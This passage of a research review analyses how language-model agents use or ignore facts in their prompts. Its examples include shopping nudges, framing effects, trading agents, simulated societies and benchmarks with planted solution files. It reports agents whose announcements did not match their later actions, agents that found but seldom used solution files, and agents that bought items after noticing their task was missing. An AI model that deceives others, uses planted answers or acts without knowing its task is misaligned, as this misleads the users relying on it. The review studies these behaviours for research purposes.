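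wording gap = share choosing the safe option under gain wording − share choosing it under loss wording

| Wording gap (points) | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

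In every model, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none. In GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, the gap then grew as the limit rose, so reading more did not reliably help. All six models answered without a reasoning step, and most were older, so the figures are a poor guide to current reasoning models.

The models' choice of cards may explain much of the improvement. They nearly always opened as many cards as they could. With a limit of three or four, every model opened "Worst case" in at least 90% of runs, and five of the six opened "Reliability" more often than any other remaining card. Both cards describe the gamble's risks, and most of the others also count against it. The models could therefore have become less sensitive to the wording, or they could have collected so many reasons to avoid the gamble that the wording no longer mattered. The conditions with cards also used a different prompt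 format from the condition without them.

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same cards to 198 students. After opening no cards or one, students chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. There was no clear difference after they opened more. But the students decided how many cards to open, and the gain scenarios covered different topics and always came first, so the number of cards they opened may not explain this pattern.

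An experimenter could separate the effect of a card from the effect of choosing it by giving some runs the cards that other runs had picked, or by assigning cards at random. The basket game partly separates these effects because its nudges act at different stages. The free cells change what the player is shown, while the sale changes what it looks for. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely opened any cells, so cheaper cells could have little effect on it, yet it still chose the default basket in 99% of the games that offered one.

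### A display seen by trading agents

Most evidence of this kind comes from experiments, but *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of trading agents in everyday use between February and August 2026. The second group traded perpetual futures (contracts that track an asset's price and never expire) on about 100 assets. These agents saw a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. The listed assets accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% expected from random choice.

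Agents might have picked big movers anyway, so the researchers compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth, which was not. From 16 June to 24 July, agents opened 290 positions in third-ranked gainers and 160 in fourth-ranked ones. Using a regression discontinuity, which estimates the jump at a cut-off, the researchers found that being on the list multiplied selection by 1.75 (interval 1.49 to 2.06).

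Assets were not assigned to the list at random, so the comparison relies on the third- and fourth-ranked gainers being alike apart from the display. The researchers report that market conditions just below the cut-off were statistically identical. The argument is reasonable, but with only three ranks above the cut-off, there is little data for judging how fast interest would have declined anyway.

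The researchers also have a stake in the result, because their company, DX Research Group, built and runs both platforms. They also argue that developers should invest first in the software around the model. Most accounts in the second group traded $10,000 of pretend money at live prices, and nearly all the active agents used one model, Qwen3.7-plus.

This tests the effect of including information more than the effect of making it prominent, since the fourth gainer was missing from the list altogether. The agents had research tools but apparently often chose from the list they were given. The group lost money overall, and when agents bought assets that were already rising fast, their picks did slightly worse over the next hour than random picks from the same set.

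### When following a highlight is a mistake

An agent makes a mistake if it follows a highlight despite better information that it already has or could easily get. A clear example is accepting the fullest basket when one prize is worth 29 of the 30 points. When the agent has no better information, it is harder to say whether following the highlight is a mistake. ABxLab added the best-seller line for its experiment, but the agent doesn't know that, and on an ordinary shop page the line might well be true.

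An agent can reasonably follow a highlight when whoever added it probably knows something useful and wants what the user wants. If a user puts a nut allergy in capitals, for example, the agent should assume that it matters. This reasoning doesn't extend to a shop's highlights, because the seller wants the sale whether or not the product suits the buyer. Because some highlights are worth following, a strong response to a nudge does not by itself show that an agent chose badly.

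A better test would keep the highlight the same and vary its stated origin. The grocery shop could tell some agents that it had preselected products at random and others that the user had marked them on an earlier visit. A sensible agent would keep the user's selections and give no weight to the random ones. ABxLab came close to this test with user descriptions that varied how much the user valued expert advice, but it didn't vary who had written the recommendation or why.

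Sellers have a reason to make this problem worse. Frey and Ethayarajh, in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use the term "mecha-nudging" for subtle changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. They developed a way to measure mecha-nudging and applied the method to over six million listings on the online marketplace Etsy. If sellers learn that agents trust a "best seller" line, more of them will add it, and it will become weaker evidence that a product is popular.

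Any shop has to list its products in some order, so not every nudge can be removed. Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that developers can potentially detect and remove deliberate attacks, but that "nudges will always exist". Users can help by telling the agent what they care about, although the ABxLab results suggest that it may then neglect everything else. Halimeh and colleagues propose that websites label preselected options and popularity badges in a form that agents can recognize. These labels would help most on sites whose defaults benefit the seller, but those sites have the least reason to add them.

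## Simulated games, societies and markets

The outcome of a simulated game, society or market depends on what several agents do, whereas an agent shopping alone determines what it buys. A fact in the prompt can therefore lose its influence at more points. The fact can change an agent's reasons without changing its action, or change many agents' actions without changing the group's average result.

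### Who the other player is

The coordination games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* asked 16 models to name any city, any colour, any flower or an item from one of nine other categories. In one version, any valid answer would do. In the others, the model earned a reward only if another player gave the same answer, or only if that player gave a different one. The researchers asked each question 50 times per model and calculated how often two of the model's answers agreed. Apart from a small correction for sampling, the formula is:

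agreement rate = sum of (share of runs giving an answer)² over all answers

The agreement rate is 50% if half the runs name Paris and half name London, and 82% if 90% name Paris and 10% name London. On average, the models agreed with copies of themselves 58% of the time with no reward for matching or differing, 72% when rewarded for matching and 27% when rewarded for differing. The figures for people were 14%, 31% and 4%.

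The prompt for the two reward versions normally described the other player as another language model. In further runs, the researchers described it as an identical copy or as another person. A judge model then read the reasoning. Where the reasoning mentioned the other player at all, it mostly described the player as the prompt did. Agreement hardly changed:

| Change in agreement (points) | Matching pays | Differing pays |
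|---|---|---|
| Other player described as a copy | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Other player described as a person | +0.9 | +1.2 |

The standard errors are about half a point, so the experiment would have detected a much larger effect if there had been one.

When the goal is to give different answers, facing a copy should matter a great deal to a player, because two copies with the same prompt are likely to think of the same obscure city. Each should therefore choose at random. The models did mention randomizing more often when the prompt described a copy. They could also have done better, since the same models agreed only 12% of the time when asked to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, compared with 26% in the ordinary game. The models therefore recognized that they were facing a copy and partly worked out the implications, but their answers changed very little. The small effect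 is easier to defend when the goal is to match, because an answer that is obvious to any language model is also obvious to a copy.

However, the agreement rate can miss changes in what the models answer. If every run switched from Paris to London, agreement would stay at 100%. When asked for a positive number, the models answered "1" in 5.8% of runs with no reward and in 78.8% of runs when matching answers earned a reward. Yet agreement across all 12 questions rose by only 14 points. Descriptions of the other player could also have changed more individual answers than the table suggests.

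### Reasons that echo the prompt

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 15 published studies of people into 30 tests for agents with invented personas. One test concerns how social norms affect people's willingness to disclose sensitive information. The researchers ran it with a standard prompt and with one that encouraged agents to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk, as people do in everyday decisions.

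The word "benefit" appeared in 13 of 100 rationales under the standard prompt and 61 of 100 under the other prompt. The number of agents that disclosed rather than refused fell by about half, from 21 to 10 of 100, though Li and colleagues describe the decisions as similar. If the two sets of agents are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 21 percentage points.

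The agents' reasons changed more than their actions, but this is weak evidence about how agents use facts, because the second prompt added advice on how to decide. An agent that follows advice to weigh costs and benefits will write about benefits.

Another test in the same benchmark varies whether a website prominently links to its privacy policy. When the personas described general attitudes to privacy, at least 99 of 100 agents gave false personal details whether or not the link was there. When the researchers wrote the personas around the situation being tested, all 100 agents gave false details without the link, but only 21 did so with it. Testing only the general personas might therefore have suggested that the link has no effect on agents. But a persona written for the test may hint at what the agent should notice.

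### One vote described in two ways

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote between options A and B. Everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough other people also choose B. One prompt describes the outcomes for an individual: you will survive if you choose A, and you will die if you choose B and fewer than 50% of people do the same. The other describes the outcomes for groups: if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives.

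The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual wording and 68.8% with the group wording. Excluding replies that picked neither option, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%, a change that could be due to chance. Each model answered each prompt 20 times at a low temperature, so its answers were probably much alike. The evidence is therefore closer to 82 independent observations per prompt than to 1,640, but the effect is so large that the smaller number hardly matters.

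Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent, and they nearly are, except that the group wording gives no outcome for an exact tie. The individual wording states that choosing A is safe and leaves the reader to infer that a majority for B saves everyone, while the group wording does the reverse. The result therefore resembles Nik Khah's finding that models use a stated fact more readily than one they have to infer.

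If so, written reasoning should help, because it lets a model work out the missing fact before voting. The group wording raised the share choosing B from 0.3% to 25.4% in trials with visible reasoning, and from 5.4% to 81.1% in trials without it. This comparison is exploratory, and the trials with reasoning may have come from different models, which could explain part of the gap.

Following the wording may be reasonable, because the best vote depends on how other people vote, and a model might assume that they have read the same text. If the group wording makes most readers choose B, B is safe. The models answered with only one letter, so the study can't show whether the wording changed their expectations about other voters or just drew their attention to a different option.

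### A partner's reputation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gave each player 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 points and the other got none. The model played a single round with a stranger. Before the round, the prompt gave the model the stranger's public score, from −5 to 5, and a short history of choices consistent with that score.

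Three small thinking models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with partners who had high reputation scores than with partners who had low ones. For two small instruction-tuned models, the difference was 37 points. A partner's score always agreed with its history, so the models could have been using either.

It is less clear that they should have used this information. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so when nobody else will learn of the choice, an agent trying only to maximize its points should defect against everyone. Reputation would have no effect on an agent that never noticed the reputation score, but it would also have no effect on one that understood the score and correctly judged it irrelevant to its payoff.

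A reminder about the goal can also change how much such information matters. In 30-round games, Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best move for one round might not give the best total. The difference between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder didn't help an instruction-tuned model.

In their group experiment, the researchers told two agents in each society of five to keep cooperating even if others defected. Among instruction-tuned models, cooperation-related words rose from 1.63 to 2.95 per 100 words of explanation, but cooperation among the other three agents did not improve. The word counts don't separate these three from the two told to cooperate, who may have written most of the extra words. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the three talked more about cooperation without practising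 it.

### More attacks, but the same average survival

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates societies of 20 GPT-5-mini agents for up to 40 turns. Each agent builds industry and weapons, and can attack one of its neighbours on a network. All agents use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. In half of 96 runs, the prompt also shows each agent what its neighbours own.

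| | Neighbours' stocks hidden | Neighbours' stocks shown |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Few | Almost three times as many |
| Average survival rate | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Share of biosphere left at the end | 3.5% | 22.6% |

An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more weapons than its target, so an agent that can see how many weapons its neighbours have can pick fights it will win. This information clearly affected what agents did, but it had no visible effect on average survival.

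The survival rate of 0.55 is also odd, because 39 of the 48 runs with hidden stocks ended in extinction. If extinction left no survivors, average survival could not have exceeded 9/48, or about 0.19. The rate must therefore count all agents that no attacker had eliminated when the run stopped, including those that then lost along with everyone else. The unchanged average does not reflect a large change in how the societies ended, since runs that ended with several agents still coexisting were about twice as common when stocks were visible.

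More fighting left more of the biosphere intact, possibly because fighting destroys weapons. Under the game's rules, weapons use up the biosphere unless their owner has enough green industry to offset them. If an agent with 8 weapons attacks one with 5, each loses 5 weapons, and the attacker can take up to 3 units of industry. Bhandary and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The researchers ran each combination of settings only once, with the two conditions on separate machines. The increase in attacks is too large to dismiss easily, but the exact match in survival could be luck.

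Another change to the game let agents announce whom they planned to attack. With this change, the share of runs in which the whole society died out fell from 40% to 7%, but the agents' average survival rate also fell, from 0.65 to 0.35.

Even when the prompt didn't permit lying, 44% of the agents' announcements didn't match what they did on the next turn. When the prompt permitted lying, this rose to 65%. The researchers count every mismatch as a lie, although an agent might have changed its plan because the situation changed. Most mismatches were unfulfilled threats or attacks on a different target. Only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements promised peace before an attack.

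A smaller experiment, similar to the fishery example, added one line to the prompt with the current size of the biosphere, updated every turn, and ran each condition five times. With or without this line, every society that started with a small biosphere went extinct and every society that started with a large one survived. But adding the line reduced the share of the biosphere left at the end from 73% to 57% in the large-biosphere runs, and reduced attacks from 284 to 223 in the small-biosphere runs. Agents that knew the stock was plentiful apparently used more of it, which is a sensible response. The paper's abstract, however, describes the information as reducing depletion, which contradicts the large-biosphere result.

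### What trading agents cite

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models manage portfolios of US stocks and of bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, for 50 trading days in 2025. Each prompt contained the agent's current holdings, market prices and summaries of recent news. The agent replied with a rationale and the share of its money to put in each asset. Another model then recorded which kinds of information each rationale mentioned. In both markets, the rationales mentioned news most often, followed by price history and then holdings.

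A citation count like this one can't measure how much each kind of information affected the trades. Agents may mention news most often simply because it gives them more to write about than a row of prices.

The researchers also tested whether recent decisions performed better than old ones. They replaced each day's portfolio with the one the agent had held k days earlier, using delays of up to 16 days:

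delay effect = total return with the portfolio from k days earlier − total return with the current portfolio

A negative delay effect means that the agent's newer decisions were more useful than its older ones. On Polymarket, returns fell by about 2% as the delay grew. With stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents were not guessing at random. The Polymarket result gives some support for this, but the stock result gives very little.

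Another problem is that the formula as printed compounds delayed returns over fewer days. With 50 days and a 16-day delay, it counts only 18 days. All 21 models made money on stocks, so the shorter period alone would tend to make delayed portfolios look worse. This is unlikely to explain the Polymarket result, because 17 of the 21 models lost money there.

Even with this problem fixed, the delay test would not isolate the effect of news. An old portfolio reflects old news, old prices and old holdings, so an agent that traded only on prices could also do worse with a delay. An agent that studied the news every day and sensibly left its portfolio alone would show no delay effect.

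On 13 October, after two headlines that seemed hopeful, most agents switched from betting against a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire in 2025 to betting on one. The market price barely moved, so the headlines are a likely cause, but other text in the prompt also changed that day. Replacing one headline in that day's prompt with its opposite could settle whether the headlines caused the switch. This test wouldn't need a live market because it would measure the agent's allocation, not its profit.

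### What simulations can show about people

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, collected 30 effects from classic studies of human behaviour. They had models predict the direction of each effect, then act as participants in a simulated version of the experiment. The best scores were 0.847 for predicting the effects and 0.453 for reproducing them. A model can therefore predict how people would respond to a change without its simulated people responding that way. Replication was also worse when the change acted through a longer chain of causes.

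Zheng and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. Suppose people cooperate only when they think it is worthwhile, and a policy raises the chance that they think so from 1/4 to 3/4. Simulated people have the same beliefs but always cooperate. The policy then raises human cooperation by 50 percentage points but does not change simulated cooperation. An experimenter who asked the simulated people about their beliefs would not detect this difference.

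In simulated games, information can also determine an agent's choice without changing how often it makes that choice. For example, two players, Ann and Ben, each pick 0 or 1 at random. In the next round, Ann repeats her pick. If Ben can't see what she picked, he repeats his own, and they match half the time. If he can see it, he copies her, and they always match. Ben picks 1 half the time in both cases, so comparing those rates would miss the effect of seeing Ann's pick. A swap test would reveal it, because Ben picks whichever number he is shown.

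How researchers build the prompt can also determine the result. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents gradually settle on a shared name, either M or Q. They then changed one detail at a time and ran each version 20 times.

| Version | Runs that settled on M | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Closest reconstruction | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Agent's memories listed oldest first | 45% | 26% to 66% |
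| Model addressed as a player | 100% | 84% to 100% |

In the original study, the prompt addressed the model as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. A reader could easily miss this detail and write "you are a player" instead. With that wording, every run settled on M in the reconstruction by Downes and colleagues. They used a different model from the original study, so their result shows how fragile such a simulation can be but does not show that the original finding was wrong.

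The order of the memories in the prompt seems to have changed individual choices, but 20 runs per version were too few to show whether it also changed what the group settled on. To test single decisions, the researchers gave the model pairs of histories that were identical except that M and Q were swapped. The model favoured M by 20.0 points when recent memories came first and by 2.1 points when old ones did.

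Formatting can matter as much in some models. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which writing the same persona as prose, bullet points or a table changed the cooperation rate by 76 points. The same changes moved DeepSeek-V3's rate by only about 1 point.

Published descriptions of simulations often leave out how the prompts were arranged. ODD is a standard template for describing simulations built from individual agents, and *ODD+LLM* extends it to language models. Researchers using the extension are meant to report, among other things, the order of the prompt's parts, which parts go in the system prompt and which in the user's message, and how the program shortens the agent's history. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found that in 77% of cases a reader could not determine the details of how the prompts were built and the outputs interpreted.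 No paper fully specified its main call to the model. A reader told that a fact had no effect may therefore be unable to tell where it was in the prompt, or whether it was still there when the agents acted.

### Checks before treating a null result as indifference

Even a reliable null result is about the simulated agents, and only data from people can show whether people are indifferent too. Before concluding that the agents themselves are indifferent to a fact, a researcher should make several checks:

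- **Presence and recall.** Read the saved prompt from the turn that matters, and ask the model about the fact in a separate request.
- **A reason to respond.** Work out whether the fact should change the choice of an agent with this goal. In a private, single-round prisoner's dilemma, a partner's reputation shouldn't matter to an agent that wants only points.
- **A change that should work.** Vary something that ought to have a large effect, such as the payoffs. If that does nothing either, the simulation probably can't detect the effect of the fact.
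- **Individual actions.** Compare what agents do under each value of the fact before looking at averages for the group.
- **Other prompts.** Repeat the test with a different persona and with the fact in another position.
- **Enough independent runs.** Check that the confidence interval rules out effects large enough to matter. Agents in the same society influence one another, so 20 agents in one run count as one observation of the group, not 20.

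## Facts an agent has seen and then ignores in long tasks

An agent working on a long task collects most of its facts itself, by opening files and calling tools. It may need a fact long after reading it, or come across one that it wasn't looking for. In several experiments, agents acted as if they had never seen such facts, even though the facts were still in their prompts. Agents also ignore things they have just read, so distance in the prompt doesn't fully explain the problem.

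### How a fact recedes during a task

*CarryOn* (2026), which presents a system for choosing what an agent keeps in its prompt, describes a typical case. At step 2, the agent reads in a calendar that an event called "Strategy by Charlie" starts at 14:10, and at step 21 it needs that time to fill in a table. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the calendar entry is by then about 19,000 tokens back. Permanently dropping old material would be risky, because in 365 of 909 runs the system left some evidence out of at least one decision and later selected it again.

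As a prompt grows, agents can also start to ignore limits and instructions near its beginning. According to *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), the prompt of an agent controlling a robot arm holds tens of thousands of tokens by the time the arm nears an obstacle, while the rule about the obstacle is near the beginning. The system in that paper therefore stores the obstacle's location outside the prompt and checks each route before the arm moves. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that failures to follow formatting rules read at turn 2 rose with the amount of text in the prompt, not with the number of turns.

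In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), a trained model edited the history of agents answering hard research questions. Agents built on Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models then gave fewer wrong answers, mainly because they were less likely to forget part of the question or give up early.

An agent that loses facts in compaction can look as if it is ignoring them. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which mismatched settings made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, so the agents kept only a fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30, an increase that could be mistaken for poor judgement.

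### Solutions planted in the agent's environment

Engländer and colleagues ran their planted-solution test on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, the set of simulated phone apps, the solution was a command in the help text. In Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software), it was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. The researchers measured two rates:

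discovery rate = runs in which a command's output reveals the solution / all runs

interaction rate = runs in which the agent issues a command that refers to the solution / all runs

An agent that opens the file and then disregards it still counts as interacting, so the second rate is a generous measure of use.

| Discovery rate, then interaction rate | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
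|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2%, 37.1% | 98.2%, 17.4% | 97.5%, 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6%, 49.9% | 53.4%, 5.9% | 100%, 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 79.7%, 50.3% | 93.9%, 14.8% | 90.8%, 6.3% |

Planting the solution raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench and from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld.

On the same Terminal-Bench task, gpt-oss-120b could interact with the file in one run and not in another. It interacted with the file in 37.1% of single runs, but on 82.5% of the tasks it did so in at least one of ten runs.

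### Tools, reasoning effort and instructions

Giving agents a file-editing tool made them less likely to look at the solution. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing instead of examining its surroundings. However, in the second program the model solved only 5.8% of the unmodified tasks without the editor, compared with 50.8% with it. An agent that keeps getting stuck has more reason to look around, which could explain some of the drop in that program's interaction rate.

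More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the rate was 11.1% at low effort, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. Among runs that found the file, it rose from 17.7% to 45.7%, so the increase wasn't only due to finding the file more often. On SWE-Bench, the overall rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, but on AppWorld it stayed near zero at every setting.

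Instructions moderately raised the interaction rate on Terminal-Bench, from 23.1% with a basic prompt to 29.3% with an instruction to explore first and 37.1% with an instruction to investigate every file found. The last was the standard prompt for the benchmark, so the 37.1% in the table comes from agents that had already been told to look at such files. Agents given this prompt also had the best single-run results on the unmodified benchmark, solving 44.5% of tasks instead of 40.0%.

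A reminder worked better when it came just as the agent found the file. When gpt-oss-120b first came across it, the researchers inserted a message asking the model to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant, and the interaction rate rose to 53.3%. Telling the agent at the outset to find and run the file raised the rate to 95.0% and the share of tasks solved to 81.7%, so the model was able to use the solution.

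### Distrust or inattention

An agent might leave a file called solution.sh alone because it could be a trap. To test this, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's reasoning over the three turns after each time it saw the solution. The table covers runs in which gpt-oss-120b found the solution but didn't interact with it.

| Agent's reaction | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
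|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the solution | 50.0% | 96.8% | 78.3% |
| Mentioned it but made no plan to use it | 44.6% | 0.8% | 21.0% |
| Suspected a trap | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Planned to use it but didn't | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GLM-4.7's own runs contained no suspicion either. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents don't register the solution as relevant. That fits SWE-Bench well, but on Terminal-Bench the agent mentioned the solution in nearly half of these runs, so it had noticed the file but didn't use it. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps and went straight on to the phone app.

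An agent's reasoning can leave out things that affect its choice, so some agents may have been suspicious without saying so. The judge also had no category for an agent that thought using the answer would be cheating. But if agents were avoiding the file on purpose, more reasoning and a neutral reminder probably wouldn't have made them so much more likely to open it. Inattention is the better explanation, or at least a failure to see why the file mattered.

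The file's name made almost no difference. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and with the much more prominent SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0%. On Terminal-Bench, the rate was 37.1% for solution.sh and 37.5% for README.md, a name agents often see. This is some evidence against the idea that the agents ignored the file because it was unusual.

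### Facts overlooked just before an action

A planted answer is unusual, so findings about it might not apply well to ordinary facts. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs from AppWorld and 30 from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. For each run, they checked whether the prompt already contained the information needed for the action that failed.

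| Failed runs | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked: the information was in the prompt | 20 (66.7%) | 10 (33.3%) |
| Incomplete: the agent never obtained it | 8 (26.7%) | 11 (36.7%) |
| Other | 2 (6.7%) | 9 (30.0%) |

The ALFWorld figure is probably too high. A script labeled the failures, and it counted nearly every failure that came after the agent had seen the target object as an overlooked fact. This would include an agent that picked up a mug but never washed it, even if it remembered the mug and failed because it got stuck in a loop. For AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 read each run and separated overlooked facts from reasoning errors, misread tasks and misused commands. That makes the 33.3% figure more believable, although with only 30 runs its 95% interval is about 19% to 51%. Both figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how often agents overlook facts in general.

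Jiang and colleagues built a check that runs before every action that changes something, such as sending money or placing an order. Suppose a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, and the shopping cart already contains three other things. The check works as follows:

1. The agent proposes to place the order, and the program pauses it.
2. A second agent reads the task, the history and the proposed action.
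3. It looks in the history for evidence that bears on the action. If something is missing, such as the contents of the cart, it looks that up with commands that can't change anything.
4. It approves the order or rejects it. After a rejection, it passes on the evidence or suggests what to look up, but withholds its own opinion.
5. The first agent reads this and proposes a new action, such as removing the three extra items.

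In ALFWorld, the second agent writes a short report on the current situation, without approving or rejecting anything, and the first agent then chooses again.

| Tasks solved | Standard agent | With ACCORD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, AppWorld (normal) | 63.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, AppWorld (harder) | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AppWorld (harder) | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, AppWorld (harder) | 63.1% | 69.8% |
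| GPT-5-mini, ALFWorld | 70.6% | 78.0% |

### Resurfacing old facts or fetching new ones

The rise from 42.0% to 62.6% looks like strong evidence that putting overlooked facts in front of an agent helps. But ACCORD also adds instructions to the main agent's prompt, telling it to explore before it acts and to inspect real content instead of guessing. The researchers tested these additions without the check:

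| GPT-5-mini on AppWorld | Normal | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Told to inspect content | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Told to explore and to inspect content | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both instructions and the check | 78.0% | 62.6% |

On the harder tasks, the two instructions account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points. The check adds 2.2 points, or about nine tasks out of 417, which could easily be chance. On the normal tasks, the instructions add 8.3 points and the check adds a more convincing 6.0.

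The check both resurfaces facts the agent has already seen and fetches information, so none of these versions separates the two effects. The instructions mostly encourage fetching, and reading rose from 88.2% to 95.3% of calls on the harder tasks when agents used the full system. Fetching can also resurface a fact, because an agent that looks something up again puts a fresh copy near its decision. Running the check with lookups disabled would show how much resurfacing old facts contributes on its own.

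Two other results suggest that neither revising actions nor exploring early is enough. Self-Refine, a method in which the model revises each proposed action without consulting the apps, lowered GPT-5-mini's score on the harder tasks from 42.0% to 40.1%. Telling the agent only to explore at the start lowered its score on the normal tasks from 63.7% to 61.9%. Jiang and colleagues think that facts gathered so early get buried before the agent needs them, which is plausible, though a 1.8-point drop is weak evidence for it.

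### Acting without knowing the task

The most important fact in an agent's prompt is usually the task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task with "xxxx" partway through 400 runs and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The agents could either act or ask the user a question. The table shows how often they acted.

| Responses that took an action | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
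|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Agents acted more often when the history suggested an obvious next move. For example, an agent that has just carried a phone to a closed safe will usually open the safe. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next move was obvious, and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a place or a procedure.

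Opening the safe isn't unreasonable, because the history came from a run with a real task and contains clues about what the user wanted. Buying something is harder to defend. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey curtains when the researchers hid the task. It wrote that the goal was missing and that grey must have been a requirement ("otherwise why click it?"), then bought them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the missing task in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions and went ahead anyway. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar case in which a model told the user that a required word-counting tool was missing and then carried on with the later steps.

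Masking the task shows only that agents can act without one. A swap test checks more directly whether they ignore a task they can read. Liu and colleagues kept the history fixed, replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong, and measured how often the model still chose that action. They repeated the test while fine-tuning seven open models on recorded runs. In most settings, the models chose the wrong action more often as training progressed. Their attention to the words of the task also fell, while attention to the latest observation rose.

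Training a model to restate the task first didn't solve the problem. In one task, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way had to put two phones in a safe. It restated the task correctly but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original run.

A likely reason is that a model can learn to predict the recorded action in two ways. It can check what the task requires, or it can continue the pattern in the history, and ordinary training rewards both equally. Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on this ratio:

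task ratio = prediction loss for the recorded response under a different task / prediction loss under the real task

The loss is higher when the model assigns the response a lower probability. A ratio of 1 means that changing the task does not affect the prediction. The penalty applies when the ratio falls below its value before training. With this penalty, Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. So training can reduce the problem as well as cause it, at least in small models.

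### Imitating one's own history

An agent can also treat its earlier actions as examples to copy. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that, in the same situation, a model imitates its earlier responses more when it has a longer history. Across eight simulated environments, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds.

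Cutting the history removes examples the model could copy, but it also brings the instructions closer to the decision. To partly separate these effects, the researchers trained models to prefer the actions they would have chosen with a short history, then gave them the full history again. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 54.4 to 59.0, although the facts were as far from the decision as before. Llama 3.1 8B did not improve, scoring 48.3 before training and 47.9 after.

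### A maze with no history

An agent can act against information it has even without a long history. Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. At every step, the prompt showed the whole current maze and whether the agent had the key, but none of its earlier moves, so nothing relevant could be buried in an old part of the task.

The researchers trained classifiers to estimate from the model's internal activity where it thought it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each possible situation. Combining these gives a measure of how well its moves fit its beliefs:

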